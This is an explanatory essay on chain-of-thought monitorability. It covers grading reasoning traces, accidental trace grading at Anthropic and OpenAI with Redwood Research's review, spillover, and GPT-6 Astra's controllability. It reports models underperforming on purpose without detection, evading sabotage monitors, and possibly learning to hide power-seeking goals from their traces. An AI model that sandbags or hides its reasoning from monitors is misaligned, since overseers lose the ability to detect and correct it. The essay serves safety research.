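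### Approved steps or a private space

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the results of Lightman and colleagues, makes a case for grading. It argues that rewarding each correct step trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans", while rewarding only the answer may reinforce a bad process that nobody has examined. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, which discourages developers from using them, but here grading steps also found more correct answers. The announcement cautions that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics. Lightman and colleagues used step scores only to pick among finished solutions, so their results don't show how a model's reasoning changes when training rewards approved steps.

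By the end of 2025, OpenAI was arguing that developers should not grade the trace. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the trace as a private space where the model can think whatever it wants without punishment. If the score depends only on the answer, the model gains nothing by making its trace look good, and training favours reasoning that helps it reach a high-scoring answer, so the trace should stay informative. Penalising unwanted thoughts can remove them from the trace without removing the unwanted behaviour. The developer would then lose a warning sign and might mistake its absence for an improvement. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint statement by researchers from several organisations, warns that this source of information may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

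One experiment somewhat supports the idea of a private space. After a model had responded, OpenAI's researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, and gave the new text to a monitor. The monitor improved more when it could read the trace the model wrote before answering than when it saw only the answer. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming with the user but revealed more in their traces. Part of the difference may come from length, since a trace gives a monitor more text to search.

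The two positions assume different uses for the trace. In the mathematics experiments, the steps were the solution a reader would receive, so it made sense to grade them like a proof. A reasoning model writes its trace before the text meant for the reader, and a developer can use the trace as evidence of what the model is doing. A developer could therefore grade the explanation in the answer for validity and clarity, but not the trace. That would meet most of the aims of the 2023 argument, as long as training on the answer does not also change the trace.

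### Form and content

Some rewards for the trace ignore what it says. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages in its traces, so for R1 the company added a reward for language consistency:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}.$$

DeepSeek's language consistency reward gives a score of 0.85 to a 400-word trace with 60 words in another language. The score is the same whether the model admits in the trace to copying a forbidden solution or claims to have worked everything out. The reward therefore gives the model no direct reason to hide anything, while a reward for acceptable thoughts would give it one. DeepSeek reported that rewarding language consistency slightly reduced the model's performance, but kept the reward because people found the traces easier to read.

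That side effect suggests that the reward changed how the model reasoned as well as how the trace looked. Other rewards for form could do more damage. OpenAI points out that limits on time or tokens encourage a model to reason less, and a shorter trace has less room for the reasons a monitor needs. Yu and colleagues tested rewards for CIR and SR, which depend on how the trace relates to the answer, not on the trace's form or whether a grader approves of the thoughts in it.

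### Scoring how much a monitor can learn

Developers need a measure to tell whether training has made traces less informative. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Its suite has 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, which work in three ways. In some, researchers change the prompt, as in cue tests, and check whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed. In others, the problem has only a few possible solution methods, which experts list in advance, and the monitor must identify the one the model used. In the rest, the monitor must predict a property that researchers can establish independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

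The score is g-mean², the one Xiong and colleagues used. It is high only if the monitor both catches the relevant cases and clears the others. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the trace than with only the model's actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, though scores were very low on a test of sycophantic reasoning.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these results, reports that scores over the whole suite changed little during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and rose in the early steps. This is reassuring about answer-based training at that scale, but two runs can't show what happens at much larger scales. In April 2026, OpenAI released data and code for its evaluations and added the scores to the system cards (the safety reports published with a model) of several earlier models.

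### Graders that saw traces by accident

A policy of leaving traces ungraded works only if the training software implements it. Redwood Research, which studies how to reduce risks from misaligned AI, describes several failures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward function access to the trace in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the company did not notice it for a long time. According to a statement quoted in the comments, it occurred in tasks that required operating a computer's graphical interface, in office work, and in a small set of science and engineering problems.

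An earlier error had exposed reasoning traces in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. With Opus 4, the cause seems to have been uncertainty within the company about whether to avoid training on traces.

Redwood argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain a trace, a sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one. For the smaller error, that chance is at most 1%. A developer can look for rare exposures automatically by changing only the trace and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

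In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect trace grading, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had also graded traces in some of them. A grader that could see the trace had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected.

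A grader that can see the trace does not necessarily penalize unwelcome thoughts. When checking whether a spreadsheet is correct, it may ignore the trace, or it may score more generously because the reasoning sounds confident. The harm these errors did therefore depends on how much the trace changed the scores and what the model could learn from those changes.

### What OpenAI's evidence rules out

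OpenAI investigated the accidental grading and concluded that it was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It showed a draft to Redwood Research, which published its own assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review examines two main pieces of evidence.

OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the trace with scores from graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference. The monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. This evidence makes it very unlikely that graders reacted strongly to what they read in traces and that the models' traces changed greatly as a result, though this was plausible before the investigation.

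The comparison could still have missed a small effect on the grader. Two graders that can't see the trace will sometimes disagree because their instructions differ slightly. If this happened 3% of the time, as Redwood supposes it might, the comparison could not rule out that access to the trace changed 1% of scores. Rarer effects are even harder to detect. To reliably distinguish a disagreement rate of 3.1% from one of 3.0%, OpenAI would need more than 400,000 graded trajectories for each.

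Redwood then describes a case in which such an effect would matter. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model's trace mentions a goal of gaining power that its developers never intended, and that the grader lowers the score only in those trajectories. The share of all trajectories involved is

$$1.5\%\times 0.1\% = 0.015\times 0.001 = 0.000015,$$

or 1.5 in 100,000. The review prints a figure ten times as large, 1.5 in 10,000. That figure is correct for a different case in one of its footnotes, where access to the trace changes 1% of the affected grader's scores.

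During training, the model might stop mentioning the goal while its traces otherwise stayed the same. The monitorability score would then hardly change, because it depends on how well monitors detect other things, such as hints and test cheating. Even if the score in one of 24 equally weighted environments fell by 0.1, the average would fall by only 0.004.

Whether such a small share of the training could have this effect depends on the total amount, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood roughly guesses that the whole run might have contained ten trillion tokens. On that guess, the footnote's case involves 1.5 billion tokens and the hidden goal's case 150 million. Redwood thinks the larger amount could exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly such pressure damages traces. The corrected figure makes that comparison less secure for the hidden goal,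 but the concern remains.

The estimate also assumes that weak pressure on many trajectories has the same effect as strong pressure on proportionately fewer. Redwood says that this holds in theory for simple training algorithms when each update is small, and that it knows of no strong evidence against it, but teams that train the largest models probably know more.

### Why Redwood was still largely reassured

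Redwood nevertheless mostly agrees with OpenAI. It estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. It tentatively sees about a 3% chance that the accidental grading taught them to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or similarly worrying thoughts. These are personal estimates, but the reasons behind them are fairly strong.

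OpenAI also ran experiments that put pressure on traces, for example to sound more confident. All but one applied this pressure to more samples than had been affected in the training of any released model, and the traces did not change substantially at the amounts tested. This is good evidence about the properties OpenAI tested. Redwood points out that a rare admission might disappear sooner than a general habit such as sounding confident, and would like OpenAI to test that directly.

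People or automated monitors at OpenAI may also have read enough trajectories to notice if one in a thousand mentioned an alarming goal. If a model did have such a goal, its trace would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. Redwood's reasoning resembles METR's finding about difficult clues. A model can easily leave out a passing remark about its goals, but it may need written reasoning to plan a complicated action. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that something was wrong with the model, and they would also risk subtler misbehaviour and passing the problem on to later models.

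How convincing this evidence is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood says the evidence looks very reasonable if the missing details favour the company, and somewhat weaker if one ignores the claims OpenAI shares no evidence for. It would not convince someone who assumed that OpenAI had selected the evidence to reassure readers. But OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication, which is some evidence against selective reporting.

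### Pressure that bypasses the grader

Redwood's review of OpenAI's evidence warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, because rewards for the output can also change the trace, an effect called spillover. The same network writes both texts, so a habit it learns in its answers, such as avoiding certain admissions, may carry over to its reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues studied models that wrote only one text, but spillover could cause a similar problem in separate traces even if no grader reads them.

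Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into traces than OpenAI's do. He suspects this is mainly due to spillover, not the accidental grading, because Anthropic's models don't separate thinking from output very strongly and sometimes think in the output. The companies' models differ in many other ways that could also explain the gap.

Text from older models is another possible cause. Developers sometimes train a new model to imitate an earlier model's outputs, and if the earlier model's reasoning traces leave things out, the new model may learn to do the same. Removing the fault from the latest training run would not remove it from this text. A commenter on the review adds that imitating even informative traces could do harm by teaching the new model that a trace should look tidy.

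OpenAI's later paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) partly supports this concern. It studies two abilities that could make a trace less useful. One is solving problems without writing a trace, which leaves a monitor with nothing to read. The other is controllability, or how well a model can change its trace when told to. Models reason better without a trace if their initial training made them better at predicting text, and some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase controllability. None of these causes requires a grader to read the trace. The two abilities are imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but the researchers infer that more capable models will become harder to monitor.

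### Policies after GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. They also call for live monitoring, with alerts that can pause a run. A monitor may therefore read reasoning that a grader may not, but this separation holds only if developers don't use the monitor's findings to set the model's rewards. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not training a model to imitate older models' text.

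Redwood notes that when Anthropic's errors came to light, the company's risk report did not rely much on reasoning traces, so keeping them informative was not one of its top priorities.

OpenAI relies more heavily on traces, and its newest model has made that reliance harder to sustain. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' limited control over their traces as reassuring. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has much more control. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, when told to modify traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

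OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. It also sometimes evades OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These findings come mostly from tests that asked for evasion, so they show what the model can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and says the model breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still calls monitorable traces a core goal of its research, but concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading them.

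The cause of the decline is in dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which part of the reasoning does not appear in ordinary language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that earlier coverage of this had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited the technique. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt about OpenAI's claim that the loss of monitorability has little or nothing to do with recurrent depth. Whatever the cause, a rule about what graders may read would not prevent a model from doing more of its reasoning outside the trace.

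OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes a four-month pilot in which six people from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, will work inside OpenAI. They will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information from their published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The post objects that this arrangement falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Even so, Apollo will have access to training data, model checkpoints and records of interventions in training,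 so it could examine some of the claims that Redwood had to take on trust.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose training the trace directly without judging the thoughts in it. Their extra stage of training would reward traces for being informative about the model's own output, using mutual information, which measures how much one text reduces uncertainty about another. If four outputs are equally likely, a trace that shows which one will follow provides two bits of information, while a trace that fits all four equally well provides none. The reward needs no human labels and no monitor, so the model can't raise it by learning what a particular monitor overlooks.

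They tested it on three models that had been deliberately trained in ways that made their traces less informative, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without that training, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. The reward still doesn't establish why the model chose its output. For example, a trace that argues for option C can predict the answer perfectly without mentioning the professor who suggested C.
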